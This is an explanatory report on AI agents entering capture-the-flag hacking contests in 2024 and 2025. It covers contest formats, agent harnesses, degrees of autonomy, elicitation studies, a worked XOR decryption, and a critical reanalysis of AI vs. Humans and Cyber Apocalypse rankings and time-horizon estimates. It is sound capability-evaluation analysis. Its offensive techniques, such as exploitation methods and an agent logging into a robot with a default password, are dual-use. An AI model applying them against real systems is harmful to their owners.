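# AI agents and human teams in open hacking competitions, 2024 to 2025

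## What a capture-the-flag contest is and how an AI agent takes part

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a computer security competition. The organisers hide short strings of text, called flags, in programs, files or servers that have a deliberate weakness. A team that finds and exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it for points. The DEF CON hacker conference has hosted a well-known CTF since 1996, and universities, companies and student clubs now run hundreds a year for teaching, recruitment and sport.

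In 2024 and 2025, AI agents also began to compete. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing the next command. Some agents appeared on the same scoreboards as thousands of human teams, and companies and researchers have since cited their ranks as evidence of how well AI systems can hack. The strength of that evidence depends on how the contest ranks its entrants, and first of all on its rules.

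### Formats, categories and points

Most public contests follow the Jeopardy format, in which every team faces the same board of separate challenges and teams do not attack each other. In *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) describe a typical challenge as files to download, a remote server, or both. One team's work on a server does not disturb another's, and teams can take the challenges in almost any order. This suits AI agents rather well, since an operator can run several copies of an agent, each on a different challenge.

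The challenge categories are fairly standard. Cryptography challenges contain a cipher with a flaw in its design or use. In reverse engineering, the player receives a compiled program without its source code and has to work out what it does. Web challenges give the player a vulnerable website to attack, for example by entering database commands in a search box. Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", means sending a running program an input that corrupts its memory in order to take control of it. Forensics covers hidden or damaged data, such as a recording of network traffic or a disk image in an obscure format. Cryptography and reverse engineering challenges often need only the downloaded files, but web and pwn challenges usually require a live connection to a server. An agent whose software cannot maintain that connection will fail them, however capable its model is.

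In the attack-defence format, each team runs vulnerable services while attacking the other teams' services. Teams earn points at regular intervals, such as every minute, for each machine they control, and they must keep their own services running, so they cannot win by switching them off. Because strong teams can lock weaker ones out early and the format is costly to run, it appears mostly at invitational events. The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), an American contest for students, is similar, but its teams only defend and the organisers supply the attackers.

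Jeopardy contests score challenges in different ways. Some give each challenge a fixed value based on the organisers' guess at its difficulty, while others reduce the value over time. In many contests, the value falls as more teams solve the challenge, and the final value applies to early solvers too, so a flag worth 500 points on the first evening might be worth 100 at the close. A team's score then depends partly on what other teams solve, and an agent that solves the easier half of the challenges may gain less from them than from a single flag that few others found.

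Speed also affects a team's rank. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report on two contests in which Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, ran a track for AI teams. Among teams that solved the same number of challenges, the faster ranked higher. If most of the leading teams solve nearly everything, their order depends on speed.

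### One challenge from file to flag

A small invented example shows the sequence. The organisers announce that every flag has the form FLAG{...} and publish a cryptography challenge worth 50 points. It consists of one text file with this line:

`29 3B 2D 28 0C 03 03 13 33 03 18 0F 04 04 11`

These are fifteen bytes in hexadecimal notation, one for each character of a secret message. A common weak cipher combines each character with a letter from a short repeating key using XOR, an operation that compares two bytes bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Because XOR reverses itself, applying it to the encrypted text and the original message gives back the key.

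The player knows that the message starts with FLAG{, because every flag does. The code for F is 46, and 29 XOR 46 is 6F, the code for the letter o. XORing the next four bytes with L, A, G and { gives w, l, o and w, so the key is the word "owl", repeated. The player applies it to all fifteen bytes, gets FLAG{old_locks} and pastes that into the scoring page. The server compares it with the stored answer and adds 50 points.

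An agent would take the same path in perhaps three turns by listing the files, printing the text and running a few lines of Python. A player who had recovered only the first part of the message could also have guessed the rest, a known weakness of flags that spell out a phrase. The scoreboard records only the team, the challenge and the time, so it does not show how the team found the flag.

### Model, harness and operator

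An AI entrant consists of a model, a harness and an operator. The model is the trained network, such as a version of GPT or Claude. The harness is the software around it, which handles prompts, tools, memory, retries and parallel runs. The operator is the person or organisation that picks the model, builds or borrows the harness, pays for the computing and starts the run.

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple harness in which the model writes a short thought and then a command at each turn. The harness runs the command on a Linux system with security tools installed and returns the first 3,500 characters of output, so that long output does not fill the model's memory. Before the twelfth turn, a second model that is better at reasoning writes a plan. Each attempt lasts at most 30 turns. If it fails, the harness wipes everything and starts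 again, for up to five attempts in total.

Scoreboard names can refer to different parts of an entry or combine several. In Petrov and Volkov's list for the AI vs. Humans contest of March 2025, "CAI" is the name of a harness, "imperturbable" is a person's handle, and "Palisade Claude Code" combines the names of an operator and Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent.

### Grades of autonomy

How much the operator does during the contest varies widely, sometimes within a single entry. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, entered its model in seven contests in 2025. In picoCTF, a large competition for high-school students, one of its researchers at times typed the challenges into the Claude chat window and discussed them with the model. Progress was much faster when Claude could run commands itself on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. In the AI vs. Humans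 contest, Claude had tools to read the challenge files and submit its own flags, and the researcher who launched it then went back to moving into a new apartment.

Some entries fall between these ends and are easy to mislabel. The developer who goes by 0ca entered an agent called BoxPwnr in NeuroGrid, a contest held in November 2025 by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and competitions. In *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), he writes that the agent worked "without any manual intervention" and that he solved nothing himself. He also writes that he watched for the moments when the models gave up and encouraged them to try something else. Even if he never supplied an idea, he was judging when a model had stopped too early, and an unattended script would have had to make that judgement some other way.

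That entry would probably not count as autonomous under the rules that Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*. They run the contests for AI-assisted solving at CSAW, a student-run security event, and sort submissions into three kinds. In human-in-the-loop work, a person converses with the model and often runs the tools. In autonomous work, people may start, stop or monitor the agent, but may not edit prompts or issue commands while it is solving. Hybrid work mixes the two, and the team has to mark the points where control passed between person and agent. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) has a finer scale of six levels, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, from 0 (no tools) to 5 (every task, in all conditions, without a human). It places most existing systems in the middle.

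Since a flag does not show who found it, Xi and colleagues require full chat logs from human-in-the-loop teams and unaltered records of every agent action from autonomous ones. A correct flag scores nothing without a record of how it was found. In their main 2025 contest, which had 16 challenges, the 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved an average of 2.7, the two autonomous teams 5.5 and the three hybrid teams 7.7. The autonomous and hybrid groups were very small, and as Xi and colleagues acknowledge, teams may have differed in experience and engineering effort. People able to build an agent may also know more about security. The results are consistent with the idea that letting the model run its own tools helps, but they are not enough to tell how much.

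### Why evaluators turned to contests

Each large developer grades the cyber risk of its models on its own scale, using tests it selects or builds, so one company's grades cannot be compared with another's. A contest gives every entrant the same tasks, and when people compete, AI agents can also be compared with humans, which few laboratory tests allow.

Anthropic lists further reasons for entering. Contests last for days, so an agent must keep working after its memory fills up. The deadline leaves no time to improve the model, and the company regards the result as an honest snapshot. The challenges are new, so the model cannot have seen the answers in training. That last reason is strong, though a new challenge may still rely on an old technique that textbooks explain at length. The deadline also has a drawback, because the result shows only what the operator got out of the model in a single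 weekend, which may fall well short of what the model could do.

Elicitation means getting the best performance from a model on a task. Laboratory tests had already gone wrong in two cases from 2024 because evaluators did too little of it.

In April 2024 Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests that included small, artificially generated programs containing a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an over-long input spill into neighbouring memory. Most models scored zero on these programs. Meta judged that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their current state. But each model received the whole source file and had to reply with a single answer string, without writing out its reasoning or running any code.

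Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, tried again with Project Naptime. They gave the models a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger, up to 16 steps per attempt and an automatic check of each answer. GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 0.05 in Meta's paper, scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

The popular summary, "from 5% to 100%", thus compares a single answer with the best of ten. Repetition was not the main cause of the increase, since twenty tries with Meta's original prompt raised the same model's score only to 0.20, all of it partial credit. Adding one sentence to the prompt that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability also raised the score of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts.

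Naptime's other main result, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on harder memory-corruption tests, is less reliable. Glazunov and Brand found that many of the test programs had an unintended easy crash, and without it their best score for GPT-4 Turbo fell to 0.55. They also warned that isolated puzzles, which always contain a bug, are very different from real vulnerability research, where much of the work is finding where to look.

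The second case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from picoCTF's practice platform. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original 2023 study. Turtayev and colleagues later dropped 15 tasks that they considered unsolvable in their setting. After a few weeks' work on the harness, they reached 81 of the remaining 85, or 79 (92%) with GPT-4o alone. The two studies used different models and task sets, although Petrov and Volkov cite the results as a rise from 40% to 92% for GPT-4o.

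The 2024 paper has a fairer comparison. On the same 85 tasks, GPT-4o with the old harness (the software around the model) solved 26 in one attempt and 43 in ten, while with the new harness it solved 79 in five attempts. Even allowing for some luck, most of that gain came from the harness.

Part of the agent's final score may come from memorized answers. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, which they took as a sign that the tasks were easy, but they also concluded that some of the benchmark was probably in the training data. Testing on new challenges would have removed that doubt.

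The models in both cases are now obsolete, and scores on the buffer-overflow tests and InterCode-CTF had both reached their ceiling before the end of 2024. The two cases' lasting effect was to lead Petrov and Volkov to open elicitation to outside teams.

### The contests of 2024 and 2025

Many teams register for large online contests but never solve a challenge, so the table gives the numbers of registered and active teams (those that solved at least one challenge) where the organisers or entrants published both.

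Counts differ slightly between sources. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) describes AI vs. Humans as a 48-hour Jeopardy contest. The table uses Petrov and Volkov's count of 158 active teams for it, while Anthropic counted 161. The NeuroGrid figures come from Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built automatic systems that found and repaired software flaws, and no humans competed as players.

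The table omits Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark because the challenges, competitors, preparation and tools had all changed since the earlier editions, and the data are not enough to separate the effects of these changes, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

| Contest | Date | Format | Teams | Human competitors | Autonomy of the AI entrants |
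|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western qualifier | 8 February 2025 | Defence against live attackers, 8 hours | 28 | Yes | Agent with terminal access |
| picoCTF | 7–17 March 2025 | Jeopardy, 41 challenges | 10,460, of which 6,533 active | Yes | Mixed, from manual chat to an agent on Kali Linux |
| AI vs. Humans | 14–16 March 2025 | Jeopardy, 20 challenges | 403 registered, 158 active | Yes | Fully autonomous agents |
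| Cyber Apocalypse | 21–26 March 2025 | Jeopardy, 62 challenges | 8,129 registered, 3,994 active | Yes | Agents from two of the AI vs. Humans teams |
| CCDC Western regional | 28 March 2025 | Defence against live attackers, 16 hours | 9 | Yes | Agent with improved terminal tools |
| PlaidCTF | 4 April 2025 | Jeopardy | Anthropic gives no count | Yes | Anthropic gives no details |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | 12–14 April 2025 | Jeopardy | Anthropic gives no count | Yes | Anthropic gives no details |
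| Airbnb contest | 24–26 June 2025 | Jeopardy, 30 challenges, by invitation | About 180 | Yes | Anthropic gives no details |
| CSAW, main AI-assisted contest | 2025, over ten days | Jeopardy, 16 challenges | 75 registered, 22 with valid solutions | Only together with AI | Human-in-the-loop, hybrid and autonomous |
| NeuroGrid | 20–23 November 2025 | 36 challenges, 72 hours | 1,337 human and 156 AI registered; 441 and 87 active | Yes | Agents under human oversight |
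| DARPA AI Cyber Challenge | 2024–2025 | Finding and repairing software flaws | Teams of builders, with automatic systems | No | Fully automatic |

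## The AI vs. Humans contest of March 2025 and how its ranks were produced

AI vs. Humans is among the best documented of these contests. Its organisers, Palisade Research and Hack The Box, each published results, and two of the AI entrants described their own runs. It ran for 48 hours from 15:00 UTC on Friday 14 March 2025. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade, call it the first event to set fully autonomous agents against experienced human teams in public and in real time.

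The contest offered a $7,500 prize pool and little other reward. CTFtime, a website that ranks teams across many contests, gave it a rating weight of zero, so winning did not improve a team's standing there. Some experienced players still entered, but the contest was open to anyone, and participants ranged from casual players to professionals.

### Recruiting the AI teams

Petrov and Volkov sent 14 invitations. Nine went to start-ups that build AI for offensive security, three to researchers who had published on hacking agents, and two to developers of the most advanced models. None of the start-ups accepted, and most never replied. One research team and one model developer accepted. Three individuals and one start-up, the Spanish company Alias Robotics with its harness CAI, entered without an invitation.

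The organisers had expected the start-ups to want the publicity, since "our agent outperforms X% of humans" makes a good advertisement. They later guessed that the companies either sell to particular customers and don't need public proof, or earn their reputation elsewhere, for example in bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws in real products. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that an agent from the start-up Xbow had just reached first place on the global leaderboard of HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform.

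The AI side of the contest therefore consisted of a few volunteers and two agents that Palisade ran itself. Almost no companies that specialised in hacking agents took part, so the results probably understate what AI agents could do in March 2025. The small, self-selected field also makes the contest a poor way to compare different developers' models.

### Choosing the challenges

All 20 challenges were in cryptography or reverse engineering, with no web or pwn challenges. Palisade picked these categories to make entry easy, since the harnesses would not need a live connection to a server. Hack The Box later listed web exploitation among the techniques the agents had handled easily, but both the CTFtime listing and the company's own event description mention only cryptography and reverse engineering.

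CTFtime lists the contest's difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium". Palisade set the difficulty by running its React&Plan agent, the simple harness from Turtayev and colleagues' 2024 paper, on older challenges in the Hack The Box style and aiming for a level at which that agent would solve about half. This left room for stronger entrants to score higher.

React&Plan solved 14 of the contest's 20 challenges. Part of that excess may be luck, since 20 challenges is a small number. The larger problem was that React&Plan finished last among the AI entrants in Palisade's table. Petrov and Volkov had set the difficulty using an agent that was already much weaker than those other people could enter, including a colleague who ran Anthropic's Claude Code with a prompt about CTFs. They write that the AI teams far exceeded their expectations and "quickly saturated the challenges".

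### The results

The table gives Palisade's results for seven agents. The last two columns show each rank divided by the number of registered teams (403) and by the number of active teams (158).

| Agent | Entered by | Solved | Rank | Share of registered teams | Share of active teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Start-up, uninvited | 19 of 20 | 20 | Top 5.0% | Top 12.7% |
| Palisade Claude Code | Organiser | 19 of 20 | 21 | Top 5.2% | Top 13.3% |
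| FCT | Model developer, invited | 19 of 20 | 30 | Top 7.4% | Top 19.0% |
| imperturbable | Individual, uninvited | 19 of 20 | 33 | Top 8.2% | Top 20.9% |
| Cyagent | Researchers, invited | 18 of 20 | 34 | Top 8.4% | Top 21.5% |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual, uninvited | 14 of 20 | 65 | Top 16.1% | Top 41.1% |
| Palisade React&Plan | Organiser | 14 of 20 | 66 | Top 16.4% | Top 41.8% |

FCT was almost certainly Claude. Its 30th place and 19 solves match the result reported in Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), and Palisade lists FCT as the only model developer that accepted an invitation.

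Petrov and Volkov present these scores as evidence that crowdsourcing, through a modest prize open to anyone, gets more out of AI models than one organisation's in-house testing. The table supports this claim less than they suggest. Outside teams beat React&Plan by up to five challenges, but so did Palisade's own Claude Code agent, which finished one place behind the best outside team. A fairer reading is that several people tried several approaches at once and the better ones worked, which an organisation could also do internally.

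Their description of the agents as fully autonomous also needs a qualification. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *CAI* that their agent competed in a "mostly autonomous setup", with a little human supervision, but they do not say what the supervisor did. The top-ranked AI entrant may therefore have had some help, perhaps trivial, that Claude did not have.

### Seven agents or eight teams

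The published accounts disagree about how many AI entrants there were, how many of them solved 19 challenges and how many teams took part.

| Source | AI entrants | With 19 solves | Active teams | Best AI rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | 7 agents from 6 teams | 4 | 158 | 20 |
| Hack The Box | 8 teams | 5 | About 150 human teams | 20 |
| Anthropic | 8 teams | Not stated | 161 | Not stated |
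| *Cybersecurity AI*, by CAI's developers | Not stated | Not stated | 163 | 21 |

Most of the disagreement disappears if Palisade's table leaves out one entrant that solved 19 challenges and ranked somewhere from 22nd to 29th. There would then be eight AI entrants, five of them with 19 solves. This would explain why Anthropic ranks Claude fourth among the AI teams, although Palisade's table has only two agents above FCT. Palisade's recruitment list also suggests an omission, since it counts three individuals who came forward but names only two. This explanation fits the numbers exactly, but nobody has confirmed it.

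The total number of teams is less certain. Adding the missing entrant and counting Palisade's two agents separately raises it from 158 to 160, but Anthropic gives 161 and *Cybersecurity AI* gives 163. These differences barely change the percentile, since rank 20 of 158 is the top 12.7% and rank 21 of 163 is the top 12.9%.

News reports repeated whichever count their source used. Axios reported five of eight, and The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reported four of seven.

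### Registered teams and active teams

The choice between registered and active teams matters much more. CAI's 20th place puts it in the top 5% of all 403 registered teams, which is the figure in Petrov and Volkov's abstract. The body of their paper also gives its rank among the 158 active teams, those that solved at least one challenge, as the top 13%.

The gap comes from 245 teams that registered but never submitted a correct flag. They sit at the bottom of the list, which raises every other team's percentile. A team that solved only the easiest challenge, one minute before the close, would have finished 158th at worst, in the top 40% of registered teams.

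The Decoder used the more flattering figure, reporting that the best AI team had finished in the top 5%, "meaning most AI teams outperformed the majority of human competitors". Most AI teams did outperform the majority, but one agent's rank can't show that. The evidence is in the lower rows of the results table, where even the weakest agent is in the top 42% of active teams. The headline, that AI agents outperform human teams, is true of the typical active team but not of the 19 human teams that solved every challenge.

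Teams with at least one solve make a better denominator for percentiles than all registered teams, because a team with no solves may never have opened a file. But two students who solved one challenge and quit still count the same as five professionals who worked all weekend, and the scoreboard doesn't record effort. A percentile in an open contest therefore depends heavily on who took part and how long they stayed.

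Palisade was more careful in its later work. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) covers contests with strong international fields. Its main results table lists GPT-5 as 25th among 368 active teams in the ASIS CTF qualifier, a percentile of 93. A footnote gives the percentile among all 715 registered teams, which is 97.

CAI's developers mixed active and registered team counts in their chart of CAI's percentiles across 2025. The chart uses a field of 163 for AI vs. Humans, roughly the number of active teams, but all 8,129 registered teams for Cyber Apocalypse, held the following week. It also plots peak ranks, reached partway through each contest, beside final ranks. CAI's peak in AI vs. Humans was sixth.

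### The ceiling at 19 challenges

Ranks in the upper part of this scoreboard are very weak evidence of differences in solving ability, because the top 33 entrants all missed at most one challenge. The site ordered teams by number of solves and then by speed. Hack The Box counted 19 human teams that solved all 20 challenges, and they fill the first 19 places. The entrants from 20th to 33rd each solved 19, and the entrant in 34th solved 18.

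This is a ceiling effect, in which the score stops separating entrants because too many of them have solved nearly everything. Four of the seven agents in Palisade's table are in that tied group, and CAI ranked 13 places above imperturbable only because it finished sooner. CAI was the first in the group to finish, which put it 20th, the highest rank possible without solving the last challenge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI captured its final flag 30 minutes before the next AI team, and that this lead earned Alias Robotics the $750 prize for the best AI entrant.

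CAI's rank also fell after it stopped competing. Its developers switched it off after about three hours, when it stood sixth. It finished 20th because at least 14 human teams completed the board during the remaining 45 hours. Both ranks are accurate and based on the same 19 flags, but the earlier one favors an agent that works quickly and then stops.

The ceiling also hides differences among the human teams. Nineteen of them solved every challenge, so the results don't show how much harder a set of challenges the best of them could have solved. The results also don't show whether CAI, Claude and the off-the-shelf Claude Code agent differed in ability, because all three solved every challenge except the same one.

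Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who developed CAI, drew stronger conclusions from the same pattern. They note that AI scores clustered near 15,900 points, the value of 19 solves, while human scores ranged from about 8,000 to 16,000, and they take this to mean that AI teams perform more consistently. But a board that is too easy also produces scores clustered just below the maximum, whatever the entrants are like.

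*Cybersecurity AI* treats the cluster as a sign that agents had reached a limit on ordinary Jeopardy challenges. The contest is too narrow to support that conclusion, with 20 challenges in two categories and none rated above Medium. The paper also contrasts a 95% solve rate for AI teams with 71% for "top human teams". The human figure cannot be right as stated, because the top 19 human teams solved every challenge. The AI figure covers only the five best AI entrants. If there were eight, as Hack The Box says, their average was 88%.

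### Claude's late start

Claude's result shows how much timing could change a team's rank within the tied group. Anthropic's researcher, busy with his move, launched Claude 32 minutes late. Axios, describing what can only be this contest, reports that Claude then solved 11 challenges in its first ten minutes and five more in the next ten, which put it in fourth place at that point. It finished 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams.

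Anthropic then replotted the results as if Claude had started on time. With the same 19 flags, Claude would have ranked 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams. Starting 32 minutes late had lowered its rank by eight places.

The recalculation is a reasonable illustration but a weak ranking, because it adjusts only Claude's start time. The contest opened on a working Friday in Europe and the Americas, and some human teams surely began after work or on Saturday morning. If their start times were corrected in the same way, Claude might gain fewer places, or none.

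The new rank of 22nd is also hard to reconcile with Palisade's table, which has CAI in 20th place and Palisade's Claude Code agent in 21st. A team in 22nd would be behind both, so it could not be first among the AI teams. Anthropic says about 14% of human teams solved the hardest challenge, which may explain the rank. There were 161 teams, eight of them AI, so 14% is about 21 human teams. If all 21 solved every challenge, 22nd would be the best place open to a team with 19 solves, and Claude would be first in the group tied on 19. Hack The Box counted 19 teams that solved every challenge, which puts the first team in that group at 20th, where Palisade has CAI.

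The published times are also hard to reconcile. If CAI captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team did, then finishing 32 minutes earlier would have put Claude ahead of CAI only if Claude had finished within two minutes of that next team. Assuming the site broke ties by the time of the last flag, the eight entrants ranked between Claude and that team would have had to finish in the same two minutes. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong, or the tie-break worked in some other way. Starting on time would still have moved Claude near the front of the tied group, but it is unclear whether it would have beaten CAI.

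### Speed against the best human teams

Petrov and Volkov compared the median progress of the three best agents with that of the ten best human teams over roughly the first two hours. The two medians rose together for almost the whole period. Hack The Box also found that the agents often solved a challenge within minutes of the first human solve. CAI finished the ThreeKeys challenge before any other entrant, four minutes ahead of a human team.

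Petrov and Volkov were surprised that people could keep up, and asked some of them how they did it. The players credited long experience and said they already knew the standard techniques for this kind of problem. One had spent years on internationally ranked teams. The contest suits such players, who recognise a familiar weakness and apply a tool they know. It also suits language models trained on published solutions to old challenges, which may be doing something similar.

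There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The chart shows ten of about 150 human teams but three of seven or eight AI agents, so the humans in it are a much more select group. If anything, that makes the agents' speed more impressive. Teams also differed in size. Many of the leading human teams had five members, although a pair came second overall, and Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once on different challenges. Its staff think that one copy for each of the 20 challenges might have been faster still.

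The chart's two-hour cutoff matters more. CAI was still sixth when it stopped after three hours, so at least 14 of the 19 human teams that solved every challenge must have finished after that. The chart therefore covers the period when the agents captured nearly all their flags, and ends before most of the strongest human teams overtook them.

### The challenge no AI team solved

Every AI entrant failed the same challenge. The organisers have not established why, but Hack The Box, which supplied the challenges, offers two guesses. The solution may have required running the challenge's program and copying its memory at the right moment. Or the program may have hidden its instructions so well that a player had to extract pieces of it, put them in order and rebuild working code before reading any of it.

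To support its memory hypothesis, Hack The Box claims that AI coding agents can only read code and "do not actually run the code", which is wrong about the agents in this contest. React&Plan runs every command that its model writes on a Linux system, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues print a session in which CAI scans a network and logs in to an industrial robot with its factory password. Both agents can therefore start other programs too.

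A narrower version of the hypothesis could still be true. An agent may be able to run a program but use a debugger badly, because debugging involves pausing the program, inspecting it and stepping forward many times, which is clumsy in a harness that returns one block of text per command. Checking this would require a log of an agent attempting the challenge, and the published accounts include none.

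Hack The Box then undermines both guesses. After saying that it has no confirmed cause, it recommends giving agents vision and concludes that the only obstacle was "the format of the data", as if the challenge had been an image, though nothing else in its account suggests it was.

Anthropic's simpler explanation is that the challenge was hard. It had the lowest solve rate among human teams, about 14%, and Claude usually struggled where other competitors did. This explanation fits the results of the whole field, but it fits those of the top teams less well. Twenty-eight human teams and, by Hack The Box's count, five AI teams solved at least 19 challenges. Nineteen of those human teams solved every challenge and none of the AI teams did, so human teams that could solve the other challenges could usually solve this one as well.

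Five failures are weaker evidence of a special blind spot than they look, because the AI entrants were not independent of one another. Some shared a model family, and agents built on similar models tend to get stuck in similar places. Lack of time may be another cause. CAI's developers switched it off with 45 hours left, and most of the human teams that finished the board needed more than three hours. CAI, at least, tried for only one afternoon and might have solved the challenge with another two days.

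## Cyber Apocalypse 2025 and the conversion of contest results into human working time

A week after AI vs. Humans, CAI entered a much larger contest, Hack The Box's annual Cyber Apocalypse, which ran from 21 to 26 March 2025. Its developers again switched it off after three hours. The contest drew 18,369 players in 8,129 teams, and 3,994 of the teams solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov set up an AI track and invited the AI teams from the earlier event, to see how they would do in a different environment. Only two took part, Alias Robotics with CAI and Palisade with three agents of its own.

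The contest had 62 challenges in 11 categories, compared with 20 in two categories the week before. About two thirds of the 62 required the player to work on a remote machine, which Palisade had avoided in the earlier contest.

### Four agents on 62 challenges

| Agent | Solved | Rank | Share of registered teams | Share of active teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 of 62 | 859 | Top 10.6% | Top 21.5% |
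| Palisade Claude Code | 5 of 62 | 2,496 | Top 30.7% | Top 62.5% |
| Palisade Aider | 3 of 62 | 2,953 | Top 36.3% | Top 73.9% |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 of 62 | 3,199 | Top 39.4% | Top 80.1% |

One of Palisade's researchers tried out Aider, an open-source coding assistant. Palisade's other two agents had also competed in AI vs. Humans.

Petrov and Volkov write in their abstract that the best AI team placed in the top 10%, and in their conclusion that it outperforms 90% of humans. That team, CAI, ranked 859th of 8,129, which is the top 10.6% and 47 places short of the top 10%. It also beat teams rather than individual people. As in AI vs. Humans, ranking against all registered teams makes every entrant look better. For example, React&Plan placed in the top 40% after solving two challenges in five days.

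Palisade's Claude Code agent had solved 19 of 20 challenges the week before. Petrov and Volkov attribute its poor result in Cyber Apocalypse, and those of their other two agents, to a harness they had not designed to interact with external machines. This surely explains most of the drop, but it can't explain all of it. If two thirds of the challenges needed a remote machine, about 21 did not, and the agent solved at most five of those. These challenges were probably harder than those in AI vs. Humans, or came from categories that the agent handled badly. Petrov and Volkov do not break the results down by challenge, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

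As in AI vs. Humans, CAI's rank fell after its developers stopped it, but this time it fell much further. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it ranked 22nd after three hours, with 30 flags and 19,275 points, so at least 837 teams overtook it later.

CAI's 30 flags are consistent with Palisade's count of 20 solved challenges, because the contest had 77 flags across 62 challenges and some challenges had more than one. Either the 20 solved challenges held 30 flags between them, or a few flags came from challenges that CAI only partly finished. CAI captured 39% of the flags and solved 32% of the challenges.

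Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also compare CAI's first three hours in the two contests and see a clear improvement, which they link to upgrades they had made in between. CAI captured 30 flags in the second contest, up from 19 in AI vs. Humans. But AI vs. Humans had only 20 flags, so no upgrade could have added more than one there. The number of challenges solved rose only from 19 to 20. The upgrades may well have helped, but this comparison can't establish that.

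### What a 50% time horizon measures

A rank depends on who else entered, and a count of solved challenges depends on how hard the organisers made them. Petrov and Volkov therefore also tried to express the agents' ability in human working time, a unit not tied to a particular contest. They took the method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Most of its contributors work at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

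The method relies on the observation that AI agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon may itself work on those tasks for only a few minutes.

The calculation requires both successes and failures, and the better agents failed too few challenges in AI vs. Humans for it to work. In Cyber Apocalypse the best agent solved a third of the challenges, so Petrov and Volkov had enough failures.

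The first step is to give every task a human time. Kwa and colleagues paid skilled professionals to attempt most of their tasks, recorded their screens, and offered bonuses for finishing faster than others. For each task they took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Petrov and Volkov had no such timings, and instead used a measure that Hack The Box already calculates to judge difficulty. Timing starts when a participant first accesses a challenge, by downloading its files or starting its server, and stops when the participant submits the flag. The median of these times is the challenge's human time.

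The second step is to fit a curve to the agents' successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer. In its simplest form it is:

`p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)`

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes humans. For each agent, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. A statistical program picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50% horizon. The curve depends only on the ratio of t to h, so a step from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as a step from 5 to 10 hours.

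### A worked example

In this invented example, a contest has 50 challenges in five groups of ten, and all the challenges in a group have the same median human time. Three agents each attempt every challenge once, which makes 30 attempts per group.

| Median human time | Successes in 30 attempts | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
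| 1 hour | 15 | 50% | Even |
| 2 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each doubling of human time halves the odds of success, so β = 1. With h at one hour, the curve passes exactly through all five points, though real data never fit this well. The 50% horizon is therefore one hour, and the 80% horizon on the same curve is 15 minutes.

The gap between those two figures is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon is therefore dependable only on much shorter tasks.

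Errors in the human times also change the horizon. If every solver in the example took long breaks, making all the recorded times three times too long, the successes and failures would stay the same, but the 50% horizon would triple to three hours.

An error that affects only the long challenges can raise the agent's 50% horizon while lowering its 80% horizon. Suppose the typical solver of a four-hour challenge slept for 12 hours in the middle, so that the challenge's recorded time is 16 hours, and that the other times are correct. Fitting the curve again gives a 50% horizon of about 74 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes.

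### The one-hour result

From the Cyber Apocalypse data, Petrov and Volkov conclude that AI can solve challenges that need about one hour of effort from a median participant. According to the abstract, agents can "reliably" solve such challenges, but by definition they fail half of those at the one-hour mark. If METR's ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons for software tasks also holds for hacking challenges, the 80% horizon would be around 10 to 15 minutes.

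It is also unclear which humans the one-hour figure describes. The text refers to a median participant, but the caption of the chart behind the claim refers to the top 1% of human teams. The Decoder used that chart to report that agents had a 50% success rate on problems that took top human teams roughly 78 minutes. Both descriptions could come from the same calculation if Petrov and Volkov took the median solve time among the top 1% of teams. In that case the result refers to strong teams, and "median participant" is a mistake.

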